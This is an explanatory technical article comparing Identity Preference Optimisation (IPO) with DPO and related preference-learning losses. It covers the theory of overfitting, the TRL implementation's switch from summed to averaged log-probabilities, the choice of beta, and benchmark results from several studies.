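# How IPO, the preference-learning method of Bilal Piot and colleagues, fared in empirical comparisons with DPO and its rivals

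## What IPO promised in 2023, and the first reply from DPO's side

Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) is a method for training language models on human preferences. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, which first appeared in October 2023. They meant it as a correction to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which a Stanford group had released that May. They argue that DPO can overfit. When people always prefer one response in the training data, DPO's loss pushes the model ever further from its starting point, and the setting meant to restrain it no longer affects where it ends up. They support this with a mathematical argument and some very small experiments, none of them on a language model. Others have since run the larger comparisons, and their results depend a good deal on how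 they implemented and tuned IPO and how long they trained.

Bilal Piot is the third of the paper's seven authors, all at Google DeepMind. The paper doesn't list individual contributions, so neither the loss nor the proofs can be credited to him in particular. He continued to work on the subject and is listed last, the usual place for a senior author, on *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which showed that IPO is equivalent to another alignment method, Nash Mirror Descent.

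### Preference pairs and the reference model

Both methods learn from preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt x and two responses, the chosen one (y_w), which a rater preferred, and the rejected one (y_l). Training usually starts from a model that has already been trained on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A frozen copy of that model serves as the reference model, π_ref. The trained model should not move too far from the reference model, because preference data covers only a tiny part of what a model might write and the reference model is the only guide to the rest. The usual measure of this distance is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge.

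The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. A developer first fits a reward model, which gives each response a score r, and then uses reinforcement learning to find the model with the highest expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. A large β keeps the model near the reference and a small one lets it go. (The IPO paper writes τ for β.)

Raters in RLHF usually compare responses instead of scoring them, so the method needs a rule that relates comparisons to scores. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that response y beats y′ as σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is a response's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of 2.2 gives about a 90% chance of winning. A response that always wins would need an infinite lead, which causes problems for DPO.

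Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, goes through the derivation line by line. The RLHF objective has a known solution: the best model gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). Solving this for r shows that the difference in reward between two responses is β times the following quantity, the log-ratio gap:

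$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l|x)}$$

In words, h is how much more the trained model favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference model does. It starts at zero. Put βh into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the reward difference, ask for the model that makes the recorded preferences most likely, and the result is the DPO loss. IPO uses the same h in a squared loss:

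$$L_{\rm DPO} = -\log\sigma(\beta h) \qquad\qquad L_{\rm IPO} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

A response's log-probability is normally the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. In practice, IPO's results later turned out to depend on whether it used this sum or the per-token average.

### How β loses its hold

With β = 0.1, the DPO loss on this pair is 0.69 at the start of training, when h is 0. It falls to 0.47 at h = 5 and 0.007 at h = 50. The slope flattens but never reaches zero, so a larger h always lowers the loss. Changing β does not change this, because β only sets the scale of the curve. With β = 1, the loss reaches 0.007 at h = 5 instead of 50, but it keeps falling as h grows.

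The IPO loss reaches its minimum of zero at a finite value of h. At β = 0.1 that value is 5, and if h goes higher, the slope changes sign and training pushes h back down. At β = 1 the minimum is at h = 0.5, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, as intended.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the difference to what each method maximises. They write a general objective in which some function Ψ of the preference probability replaces the reward. RLHF and DPO correspond to the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), and IPO to the identity, Ψ(q) = q, which gives the method its name. Log-odds rise steeply as the probability nears 100%. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to its log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, and no finite penalty on KL divergence can offset that. The identity function never exceeds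 1, so the penalty always has an effect in IPO.

The target 1/(2β) comes from fitting h to two values, 1/β when the first response of a pair wins and 0 when it loses. Each recorded comparison counts once in each order, which gives (h − 1/β)² + h², and this sum is smallest when h is halfway between the two values.

According to the paper, the infinite case can arise even when people's preferences are not unanimous, because the labels collected for a pair can still all agree. If 80% of raters would prefer y to y′, the correct DPO solution has βh = log 4, or about 1.4. But three raters drawn at random will all choose y about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and a single rater always produces a "unanimous" record. With so many possible responses, few pairs get more than a handful of labels.

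Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF, which maximises the same objective as DPO, had avoided this problem because its reward model protects it by accident. Infinite rewards would best fit labels that always favour the same response, but in practice a reward model is regularised and underfits, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO loses that protection because it has no separate reward model. The researchers also grant that early stopping can limit the damage. This is a large concession for practitioners, since hardly anyone trains a language model until the loss stops changing.

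### Two responses, then three, then four

The paper's simplest case has no prompt and only two responses. The first always beats the second, and the reference model gives each a probability of 1/2. Against a response drawn from the reference model, the first response has an average chance of winning of 3/4, because half the time it faces itself, which counts as a tie (1/2), and half the time it faces the second response and wins. The second response's average is 1/4. Under the IPO objective, the best model then gives the first response a probability of σ(0.5/β), which is 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1. DPO's solution gives it a probability of 1 at every β.

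The experiments are only slightly bigger. In the main set, there are three possible responses and the model is a vector of three numbers, which Piot and colleagues trained for 18,000 steps with 10 random seeds for each setting. When the data ranked the three responses consistently, DPO converged on the top one at every β they tried, while IPO with a large β kept its probabilities spread out. When one response never won, DPO drove its probability to zero whatever β was, while IPO lowered it only as far as β allowed. Piot and colleagues think DPO's second failure is more common in real data, because most responses appear too rarely to get the chance to win.

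A last experiment used four responses with partly circular preferences. IPO again moved closer to the uniform reference as β rose, and DPO did not. At β = 0.1, IPO picked the fourth response, which beats each of the others 75% of the time, while DPO picked the first, which beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the rest. DPO's choice is odd because, if every pair comes up equally often, its solution ranks responses by their average win rate, and the fourth leads by 0.69 to 0.50. The particular comparisons in the sample probably contributed to this result.

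Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that these "minimal experiments are sufficient to prove" IPO better suited than DPO to sampled preferences. Their conclusion holds for the failure they describe, in a model that trains to convergence and has a separate parameter for every response. A language model shares its parameters across all responses and usually stops training after a few passes through the data. They left language models to future work and released no source code, so anyone who applied IPO to one had to write the loss from the formulas.

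### Mitchell's note: a finite target for DPO

One of DPO's own authors replied within months. Eric Mitchell posted a note on his website in 2023 under the title *A Note on DPO with Noisy Preferences and Relationship to IPO*. Its proposal, as Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, present it, is to assume that each label is wrong with some small probability ε and to train on a weighted mixture of the pair as recorded and the pair reversed:

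$$L_{\rm cDPO} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta h) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta h)$$

Mitchell called this conservative DPO, or cDPO. It is an old machine learning technique known as label smoothing. The second term grows as h grows, and the two terms balance when σ(βh) = 1 − ε, that is, at βh = log((1 − ε)/ε), which gives DPO a stopping point too.

Anyone who adopts this loss accepts the DeepMind group's diagnosis, since setting ε to zero brings back plain DPO and sends the target to infinity. The remedy is different, because label smoothing keeps the Bradley-Terry model and the logistic loss but drops the assumption that labels are never wrong. If dropping it is enough to prevent overfitting, then overfitting is no reason to give up DPO. Mitchell seems to treat the matter as open, since his reference code for DPO offers both conservative DPO and IPO, according to SourcePulse's *direct-preference-optimization*,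 a summary of the repository.

The two targets can be far apart. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, conservative DPO stops at h ≈ 22 and IPO at h = 5. In the two-response example, a gap of 22 leaves the losing response a probability of about three in ten billion, which is effectively zero. Matching IPO's target of βh = 1/2 requires ε ≈ 0.38 in conservative DPO, which assumes that more than a third of all labels are wrong. *C2-DPO* (2025) makes the same connection by rewriting IPO as classification with soft labels. Even when the targets match, the losses behave differently away from them. IPO's pull grows in proportion to the distance from the target, so it strongly pulls back a pair that overshoots by a lot, whereas conservative DPO's backward pull never exceeds βε.

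Real noise in the labels has much the same effect as assumed noise. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (November 2026) reports that after 2,000 steps on clean labels, DPO's gap stood at 1,540, while IPO's hovered around its target of 5. A second experiment added wrong labels. DPO's final gap was 1,041 with none, 114 with 5% wrong, 97 with 10% and 64 with 20%. The runaway growth that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues predicted is therefore real, but a modest share of contradictory labels stops most of it, and human preference data contains plenty of such labels.

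A fixed target also has drawbacks. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO sets the same target gap for every pair, so it separates the two responses too much when they are nearly equal in quality and too little when one is plainly better. Conservative DPO with a single ε has the same defect. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) gives an example in which conservative DPO fits the data distribution accurately but still assigns the highest probability to low-reward responses, while plain DPO can shift probability to better ones.

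### A test with 40% of the labels flipped

Chowdhury and colleagues, at Microsoft Research India, compared IPO, DPO and conservative DPO on a small language model, using preference labels they had deliberately corrupted. The model, GPT-2 Large fine-tuned on IMDb reviews, had to continue a film review from its first 20 tokens so that it came out positive. A separate sentiment classifier served as the true reward. They trained on 10,000 pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, after flipping each label with a probability of 40%. Training ran for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 1.6 passes through the data.

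They also tested their own method, robust DPO. It subtracts the loss on the reversed pair, which conservative DPO adds, and then rescales the result. On average, the loss on data with flipped labels then equals the loss that clean labels would give. SLiC, another direct method, uses a hinge loss.

| Mean reward after | DPO, clean labels | DPO | Conservative DPO | IPO | SLiC | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
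| 200 steps | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 400 steps | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 600 steps | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 800 steps | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

IPO was steadier than DPO, which dipped to 0.72 at step 400, but IPO finished lower, at 0.82 against DPO's 0.88. The standard deviations are large, between 0.3 and 0.4 for most of the noisy runs. They measure the spread among generated reviews, so they don't show how much the means would vary if the training were repeated.

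The losses suggest why IPO and conservative DPO scored so similarly. With 40% of labels flipped, the βh that minimizes IPO's loss falls from 0.5 to 0.1, while the minimum for plain DPO is at about 0.41. If conservative DPO used the true flip rate as its ε, it corrected for noise that was already in the data, which put its minimum at about 0.08. On this reading, IPO and conservative DPO did not overfit the bad labels, but hardly moved from the reference model. The test put such cautious methods at a disadvantage because it scored only reward and did not penalize drift from that model. DPO on clean labels, which has no finite target for βh, scored 0.99. Chowdhury and colleagues note that the correction behind robust DPO also works for IPO's squared loss, but their comparison includes only the ordinary version of IPO.

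Their other experiment left IPO out but did test Mitchell's remedy, conservative DPO. It used Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues with the original labels and measured how far each method raised the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses, relative to the SFT model. With Llama 2 7B as the model and GPT-4 as the judge, plain DPO gained 45.8%, conservative DPO with ε = 0.1 gained 39.2%, and robust DPO gained 51.2%. The order was the same with GPT-2 Large as the model and a Llama 2 model as the judge. Smoothing therefore made DPO somewhat worse on ordinary human labels.

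## The TRL implementation and Hugging Face's comparison of January 2024

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues released no code, so many users first encountered IPO in TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for preference training. Kashif Rasul of Hugging Face added it in December 2023 as an option in the library's DPO trainer. The release, *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, DPOTrainer*, also added conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in response to IPO, and a version of KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which learns from responses labelled good or bad.

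Switching from DPO to IPO took one setting, and the loss itself took one line of code. Clay (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) Training Note*, reproduces the function as it stood on 2 January 2024:

`losses = (logits - 1 / (2 * self.beta)) ** 2`

Here `logits` is the log-ratio gap h, and the line matches the published formula exactly. But the function takes each response's log-probability as a single number, which another part of the trainer computes from the tokens. In the first version, that part summed the token log-probabilities for every loss type, including IPO.

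The DPO and IPO derivations are both about whole responses. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. Rasul's first version summed the tokens' log-probabilities and therefore followed the paper faithfully, but within weeks Hugging Face was calling this a mistake.

### Sixty training runs

On 18 January 2024, Rasul and four colleagues published *Preference Tuning LLMs with Direct Preference Optimization Methods*, a comparison of DPO, IPO and KTO. It was an early test of IPO on full-sized chat models and was much larger than any experiment in the IPO paper.

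The Hugging Face team used two models with 7 billion parameters. They trained the SFT model behind Zephyr, Hugging Face's own chat model, on UltraFeedback, a large set of responses rated by GPT-4. They trained OpenHermes-2.5, already a strong chat model, on pairs from an Orca dataset in which GPT-4 wrote the chosen answer and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model wrote the rejected one.

According to the accompanying code, *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, the team tried each model and loss with β from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. They also tried 0.01, because they had found that a value that small sometimes worked well. Two models, three losses and ten values of β make 60 runs, with the same learning rate for every loss. The team scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on which GPT-4 marks each answer from 1 to 10.

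KTO's main attraction is that it doesn't need pairs, but here it ran on the same pairs as the other methods, in a form TRL called `kto_pair`. In the code Clay copied, this version scores the chosen and rejected responses separately. It compares each with an estimate of how far the model has drifted, taken from the other half of the batch. The results therefore don't show how KTO would do on the unpaired data it was designed for.

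In the first version of the post, IPO came last. Rasul and colleagues wrote that it had attractive theoretical guarantees but scored below the starting model in all but one setting. DPO reached the highest score, but paired KTO did better than DPO at most values of β.

### The correction

Hugging Face then consulted the IPO authors and added a note to the post. According to the note, TRL's implementation had been wrong because it summed the log-likelihoods over a response's tokens instead of averaging them. The team changed the trainer to average them for IPO, kept the sums for DPO, and left the formula in the loss function unchanged. When they reran the experiments, IPO performed on par with DPO and better than paired KTO.

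The fix came out in TRL 0.7.11, in February 2024. According to the release note, *DPO important fixes*, it gave "consistent results" in the newest experiments. Anyone who trained with IPO in the TRL releases from December until then, including for research papers, used the summed version unless they changed the code. Interpreting an early IPO result therefore requires knowing the TRL version as well as β.

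In the corrected post, the best β for the Zephyr model was 0.01 for all three methods. For OpenHermes it was 0.6 for DPO, 0.3 for KTO and 0.01 for IPO. IPO therefore did best at the lowest value tested on both models, and an even lower one might have done better. Rasul and colleagues suggested a finer search among low values.

*RLHF and alternatives*, a tutorial published on 11 March 2024 by the data-labelling company Argilla, shows how practitioners received the results. It interpreted the charts as showing that IPO helped on Zephyr but that the result did not carry over to OpenHermes, and it called the outcome "not definitive". It also warned readers they needed the development version of TRL "due to a discrepancy", although version 0.7.11 had been out for some weeks.

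Argilla was right to be cautious. IPO gained no clear advantage on the Orca pairs, though they should have suited it, since the GPT-4 answer always wins there, whatever its quality, and IPO was designed for such one-sided preferences. Training may have been too short for DPO to overfit much. OpenHermes may also have had little left to learn from this data, as its best score after preference training was only about 0.3 points above its starting score. With 80 questions, a model as judge and one run per setting, differences of that size could easily be noise. Picking the best of ten runs for each method also tends to inflate every method's score, especially for the method whose scores vary most.

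### What the same β means in each version

At β = 0.1, IPO's target for the log-ratio gap is 5. If both responses in a pair have 200 tokens, the summed version meets this target when the total gap is 5, or 0.025 per token, while the averaged version meets it when the gap is 5 per token, or 1,000 in total.

| β | Total gap sought, summed | Per token | Total gap sought, averaged | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
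| 0.01 | 50 | 0.25 | 10,000 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.025 | 1,000 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.005 | 200 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.003 | 111 | 0.56 |

The summed targets allow only small changes per token. A gap of 0.025 per token means, for instance, that the average token of the chosen response becomes about 1.25% more likely and the average token of the rejected one about 1.25% less likely. Over the whole response, a total gap of 5 multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by e⁵, or about 148. But a chat model whose token probabilities change so little will write much the same answers as before. At β = 0.9 it would hardly change at all. This fits the first results, in which IPO failed to improve on the starting model at nearly every setting.

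The averaged targets are so large that the model may never get near them. A token's log-probability can't rise above zero, so if the reference model gives the chosen response's tokens an average log-probability of −1, they can contribute at most 1 to the gap. To reach a target of 5 per token, training must lower the rejected tokens' log-probabilities by 4 on average, making each about 55 times less likely. At β = 0.01, the best setting in Hugging Face's scan, the target is 50 per token, and each rejected token would have to become more than 10²¹ times less likely.

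IPO's finite target was its whole advantage over DPO, and at these settings it has almost no effect. In the averaged version at β = 0.01, the slope of the loss, which pushes the gap wider, is still at 98% of its initial strength when the gap reaches 1 per token, or 200 in total. DPO's push at the same β and gap has fallen to 24%. At β = 0.1 and a total gap of 50, the figures are 95% for averaged IPO and 1.3% for DPO. Over the range that a short training run covers, averaged IPO restrains the model less than DPO does. It restrains the model more only at much larger gaps, where DPO would still be pushing weakly in the wrong direction, toward a wider gap.

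IPO's scores recovered in the second round of experiments after the team loosened the constraint by a factor of about 200, so the recovery can't be credited to better regularisation in the sense of the 2023 paper.

For responses of equal length L, the two versions are in fact the same method with a different β:

$$\left(\frac{h}{L} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{L^2}\left(h - \frac{1}{2(\beta/L)}\right)^2$$

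The factor 1/L² only changes the scale of the loss, and the optimisers used for language models largely cancel such changes. With 200-token responses, averaged IPO at β = 0.1 is thus summed IPO at β = 0.0005. Hugging Face's first scan, which used the summed loss, went no lower than β = 0.01, which corresponds to an averaged β of 2. The second scan, which used the averaged loss, covered 0.01 to 0.9, so the two did not overlap. On pairs like these, the summed loss with a much smaller β would have given nearly the same models as the averaged loss, so the "bug" was as much in the range of β searched as in the summing.

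### Responses of different lengths

The two responses in a real pair seldom have equal lengths, and when they differ, no change of β can turn one version into the other. Suppose a chosen response of 100 tokens has risen by 2 in total log-probability relative to the reference model, and a rejected response of 300 tokens has risen by 3. The summed gap is −1, so the model has moved towards the rejected response. The averaged gap is 0.02 − 0.01 = +0.01, so the model has moved towards the chosen one. The summed loss therefore pushes harder than it did at the start of training, while the averaged loss pushes very slightly less.

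If a response's score is a sum over its tokens, its length affects how easily training can change the score, because a longer response has more tokens contributing to the total. Averaging removes this effect but gives each token of a short response more weight than each token of a long one.

Averaging the log-probabilities also departs from the paper, whose proof concerns the probabilities of whole responses. An average log-probability is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and the proof does not apply to it. The paper's experiments could not have settled whether to sum or average, because each response was a single choice among three or four options, and the sum and the average are equal when there is only one token.

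In *Averaging Log-Likelihoods in Direct Alignment* (2024), Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues, including Gheshlaghi Azar, tried to supply the missing theory. They start from an inconsistency in normal practice. Supervised fine-tuning averages its loss over tokens, so the scale of the loss doesn't depend on response length, whereas DPO and IPO use log-likelihoods summed over tokens, which grow in magnitude with length.

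Their argument applies to all direct alignment methods. Like DPO's derivation, it starts from the known solution of the RLHF objective. Before replacing the reward with a log-ratio, however, it applies an averaging operator that converts the optimal model into a length-normalised counterpart. If the trained model is meant to match that counterpart, the replacement produces averaged log-likelihoods in the loss.

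This makes averaging consistent, but it changes the method's objective. The researchers include the operator in the derivation because they want length not to matter, and someone who wants to solve the original objective has no reason to include it. Their experimental results for averaging were also mixed, with a trade-off between the length of the generated responses and their scores.

The argument does not favour IPO over DPO either, since DPO can also average. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* traces this variant to an ablation in the paper on SimPO, a method that drops the reference model, and then to Tülu 3, an open recipe for training chat models. TRL offers it as `sigmoid_norm`, but the comparison of January 2024 had no such option. After the correction, it compared averaged IPO with summed DPO, so the two methods differed in both the shape of the loss and how they treated length. Separating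 these effects would require running each loss both ways, with a range of β suited to each of the four combinations.

### TRL, torchtune and Axolotl in 2026

TRL still averages log-probabilities for IPO, but this is now harder to learn from the documentation. For some time the manual stated that IPO averages over a response's tokens while DPO sums, and incorrectly described this as being "as per the paper". As of August 2026, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* no longer includes that sentence. Its entry for IPO summarizes the paper's case against DPO but doesn't mention averaging, whereas its entry for `sigmoid_norm` mentions dividing by the number of tokens. A reader who compares the two entries would naturally conclude that IPO sums.

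The default β is 0.1 for every loss. With IPO, this gives the target of 1,000 in the table above for 200-token responses, and a target of 100 for 20-token responses. Hugging Face describes a higher β as less deviation from the reference model, which is true within each loss but doesn't make the same β comparable across losses.

The suggested training settings are a worse trap. For most methods the *Paper Index* lists a configuration that reproduces the original paper, and for IPO it gives a batch size of 90 and a learning rate of 0.01. Both figures come from the IPO paper, but from experiments in which the entire model was a vector of three numbers. TRL's default learning rate, which is also the one listed for DPO, is 0.000001, 10,000 times smaller. Someone who used the IPO configuration to train a language model would most likely ruin the model within a few steps and might well blame the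 loss. The configuration also omits β, the one parameter whose effect the paper's experiments were meant to show.

Other libraries have taken IPO from TRL, including torchtune, PyTorch's fine-tuning library, which offered `ipo` as a loss type in version 0.2 and credited TRL's code as its basis. Its loss function, like TRL's early one, receives log-probabilities computed elsewhere in the program. Hugging Face made its correction outside the loss function, so copying the function doesn't copy the correction, and anyone using IPO in torchtune has to check how the training script combines the tokens' log-probabilities. The source code for version 0.4 mentions using average log-probabilities, but in reference to SimPO.

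Axolotl, a popular tool that lets users set up fine-tuning in a configuration file, uses TRL's trainer and so inherits the averaged version of IPO. It long treated IPO as a separate method, which users chose with the line `rl: ipo`. In March 2026 a contributor proposed phasing out that setting (BrownianNotion, 2026, *DPO support loss types*). Users would instead write `rl: dpo` and name IPO as the loss type, alone or in a weighted mixture with other losses. The proposal was still open in April.

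## IPO's rank in benchmark studies from 2024 to 2026

IPO had done worse than DPO in Hugging Face's first round of experiments and matched it in the second. Four research groups compared the methods again between 2024 and 2026, on summaries, chat and mathematics. IPO ranked anywhere from last of nine methods to first of eight. Much of that variation seems to come from the choice of β, because IPO needs a lower β than DPO and not every group used one.

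### DPO and IPO as one family

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, worked out why DPO and IPO need different values of β. Six of the ten researchers, including Piot, had also written the IPO paper. The paper treats learning from comparisons as a classification problem, predicting which of two responses the rater preferred. Applying any of the many existing convex loss functions f for classification to βh gives a direct alignment method. The logistic loss gives DPO, the hinge loss gives SLiC, and the squared loss (βh − 1)² gives IPO. This version of IPO has a target gap of 1/β, twice the original target, so a β of 1 here is equivalent to a β of 0.5 in the IPO paper.

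Early in training h is small, and a smooth f is then close to its second-order expansion:

$$f(\beta h) \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta h + \tfrac{1}{2}f''(0)\,\beta^2h^2$$

Since f′(0) is negative, the second term favours a wider gap, while the third penalises any move away from the reference model. The expression is quadratic in h, like IPO's loss, so every smooth loss in the family behaves early in training like IPO with some other β. For DPO, f′(0) = −1/2 and f″(0) = 1/4, so the quadratic has its minimum at h = 2/β, whereas the original IPO loss has its minimum at 1/(2β). DPO therefore starts out behaving like IPO with β at a quarter of the value, and running both methods at the same β keeps IPO much closer to the reference model.

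The losses differ more as the gap grows, since DPO keeps widening it and IPO limits it. But Tang and colleagues doubt that this matters much outside toy problems, because real preferences are almost never deterministic. When preferences aren't deterministic, they expect losses like DPO's to be "reasonably well behaved" too. This is a considerable retreat from the 2023 paper, which had mostly the same authors.

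They also found that holding the gap at IPO's target on the training pairs doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence. The squared penalty applies to responses in the dataset, whereas KL divergence concerns the responses the model currently writes. In their language-model runs, the penalty and the KL divergence rose together while the model stayed near the reference, but they were less closely related when β was small and the model moved far from it.

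The main experiment used a summarisation dataset with human preference labels, and an 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for the true judge. The researchers tried a range of β for each loss, trained for 20,000 steps at two learning rates and scored the model every 2,000 steps. With every loss, quality rose and then fell as the model drifted from its starting point. The losses reached about the same peak quality at similar KL divergences. In the paper's formulas, which use summed log-probabilities, IPO's squared loss peaked at a β of about 1 and most of the others at about 10. In a second test, Google's PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries. The losses again performed about equally well, and choosing the right β mattered more than choosing the loss.

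### The same β for every method

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) compared DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization), which drops the reference model and adds an SFT loss. They applied each method to three versions of Mistral 7B: the SFT model behind Zephyr, the raw pre-trained model, and Mistral's own instruction-tuned model. They trained with TRL for one epoch on 63,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and fixed β at 0.1 for all four methods.

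| MT-Bench score, starting from | DPO | IPO | KTO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 6.75 | 6.18 | 6.65 | 6.40 |
| Raw pre-trained model | 4.92 | 3.11 | 6.10 | 6.06 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 7.51 | 7.60 | 7.51 | 7.08 |

IPO scored worst from the first two starting points and best from the third. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it again did badly when training started from the raw model, answering 19.9% correctly against DPO's 36.0%. It slightly outscored DPO from the SFT model (31.3% against 30.6%) and did so by more from the instruction-tuned model (38.1% against 33.6%).

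Saeidi and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of their paper that IPO does well without SFT. In the current version, they group IPO with DPO among the methods that do poorly in dialogue without SFT, which fits the scores. They still name KTO as the best method on MT-Bench for the instruction-tuned model, although IPO scores 0.09 points higher in their own results, a lead too small to mean much on this benchmark.

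The paper doesn't specify the TRL version or whether the code summed or averaged token log-probabilities, and IPO's target at a β of 0.1 is very different in the two cases. If the code summed them, the target was a total gap of only 5. A raw model has to change a great deal to become a chat assistant, and such a small target would have stopped that change early. An instruction-tuned model has much less to learn, so the same target would have done it little harm. This would explain both IPO's worst result and its best. If the code averaged them, the target was too distant to limit how much the model changed, and the score of 3.11 needs another explanation.

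### Behind DPO on four chat models

The best evidence against IPO comes from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, because they report tuning each method thoroughly and keeping its best result. They compared eight methods in four settings with SimPO, their own reference-free method, which scores each response by its average log-probability and sets a target for the minimum margin between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses.

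In the two "Base" settings, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations, and then trained on UltraFeedback pairs. In the two "Instruct" settings, they started from the developers' chat models. Each model wrote five responses per prompt, and a separate ranking model labeled the best one "chosen" and the worst "rejected". AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, on which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with its own. Arena-Hard has 500 questions, which are more technical.

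| Setting | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected: DPO | IPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 15.1% | 11.8% | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Mistral Instruct | 26.8% | 20.3% | 16.3% | 16.2% |
| Llama 3 Base | 18.2% | 14.4% | 15.9% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 40.3% | 35.6% | 32.6% | 30.5% |

On AlpacaEval 2, IPO trailed DPO by 3.3 to 6.5 points in all four settings, ranking sixth, ninth, fourth and fourth of nine methods. It did better on Arena-Hard, ranking second to SimPO with Llama 3 Base. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge, IPO beat DPO in both Instruct settings, but Meng and colleagues warn that MT-Bench separates methods poorly.

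IPO fell furthest behind on AlpacaEval 2 in the Instruct settings, where it might have been expected to do best. It was designed with consistent labels in mind, and the labels in these settings should be more consistent than human ones because a single ranking model produced them all.

Meng and colleagues note that IPO, like SimPO, sets a target margin, but they find its full objective less effective. Their ablations suggest that the margin contributed less to SimPO's success than averaging over length did. In the Mistral Base setting, SimPO fell from 21.5% to 16.8% without the margin and to 11.9% without averaging, almost the same as IPO. In the Mistral Instruct setting, removing averaging lowered SimPO from 32.1% to 19.1%, again close to IPO. The formula they give for IPO also has no averaging, but neither does the one for DPO, which scored well above both IPO and SimPO without averaging.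 The formula also doesn't show whether the code used averaging, since TRL's IPO formula stayed the same when Hugging Face switched from sums to averages.

They recommended their settings for later comparisons, and IPO has remained a common baseline for new losses. *AMaPO* (2025), which proposes a margin that adapts to each pair, uses IPO as a baseline and describes β as the setting that adjusts IPO's margin.

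### Level with DPO at a much lower β

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough search for IPO's best hyperparameters. The team, at the Russian company T-Tech, compared eight methods, training each for one epoch from the same SFT models. They summed IPO's log-probabilities, as the original paper does, and tried six values of β from 0.0007 to 0.1 on the Llama models. With three learning rates for each β, IPO had 18 runs per setting, as did DPO. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

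| Model and task | Measure | DPO | IPO | Best β, DPO | Best β, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | Win rate against the dataset's summaries | 91.2% | 91.4% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chat | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 11.4% | 11.2% | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 26.8% | 28.2% | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics | Mean of six tests | 30.2% | 30.0% | 0.1 | 0.05 |
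| Qwen 2.5 14B, mathematics | Mean of six tests | 32.8% | 32.3% | 0.05 | 0.005 |

In a sixth setting, which used Mistral 7B trained for chat, IPO scored 24.5% on AlpacaEval 2, the best of all eight methods. On Arena-Hard, the 8B Llama model scored 19.1% with IPO and 19.0% with DPO.

IPO's lead of 1.4 points with the 8B model is not much larger than the benchmark's error, which is about 0.8 points for each score. Gorbatovski and colleagues also picked each method's best run by its benchmark score, which favours methods whose results vary a lot. They therefore also report the mean of each method's top three runs, and IPO still leads, 27.1% to 26.2%. On mathematics, where a program rather than a model can check the answers, DPO was slightly ahead at both model sizes.

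IPO's best β was lower than DPO's in all six settings, by a factor of 2 to 10. The expansion that Tang and colleagues used predicts a factor of 4, which is good agreement for such coarse grids. At these settings the two losses also have nearly the same effect for a long time, so it's not surprising that the resulting models score alike. With the best values for the 8B model, IPO's target is a gap of 500. When the gap has reached 100, IPO's gradient with respect to the gap is still at 80% of its initial size, and DPO's is at 85%.

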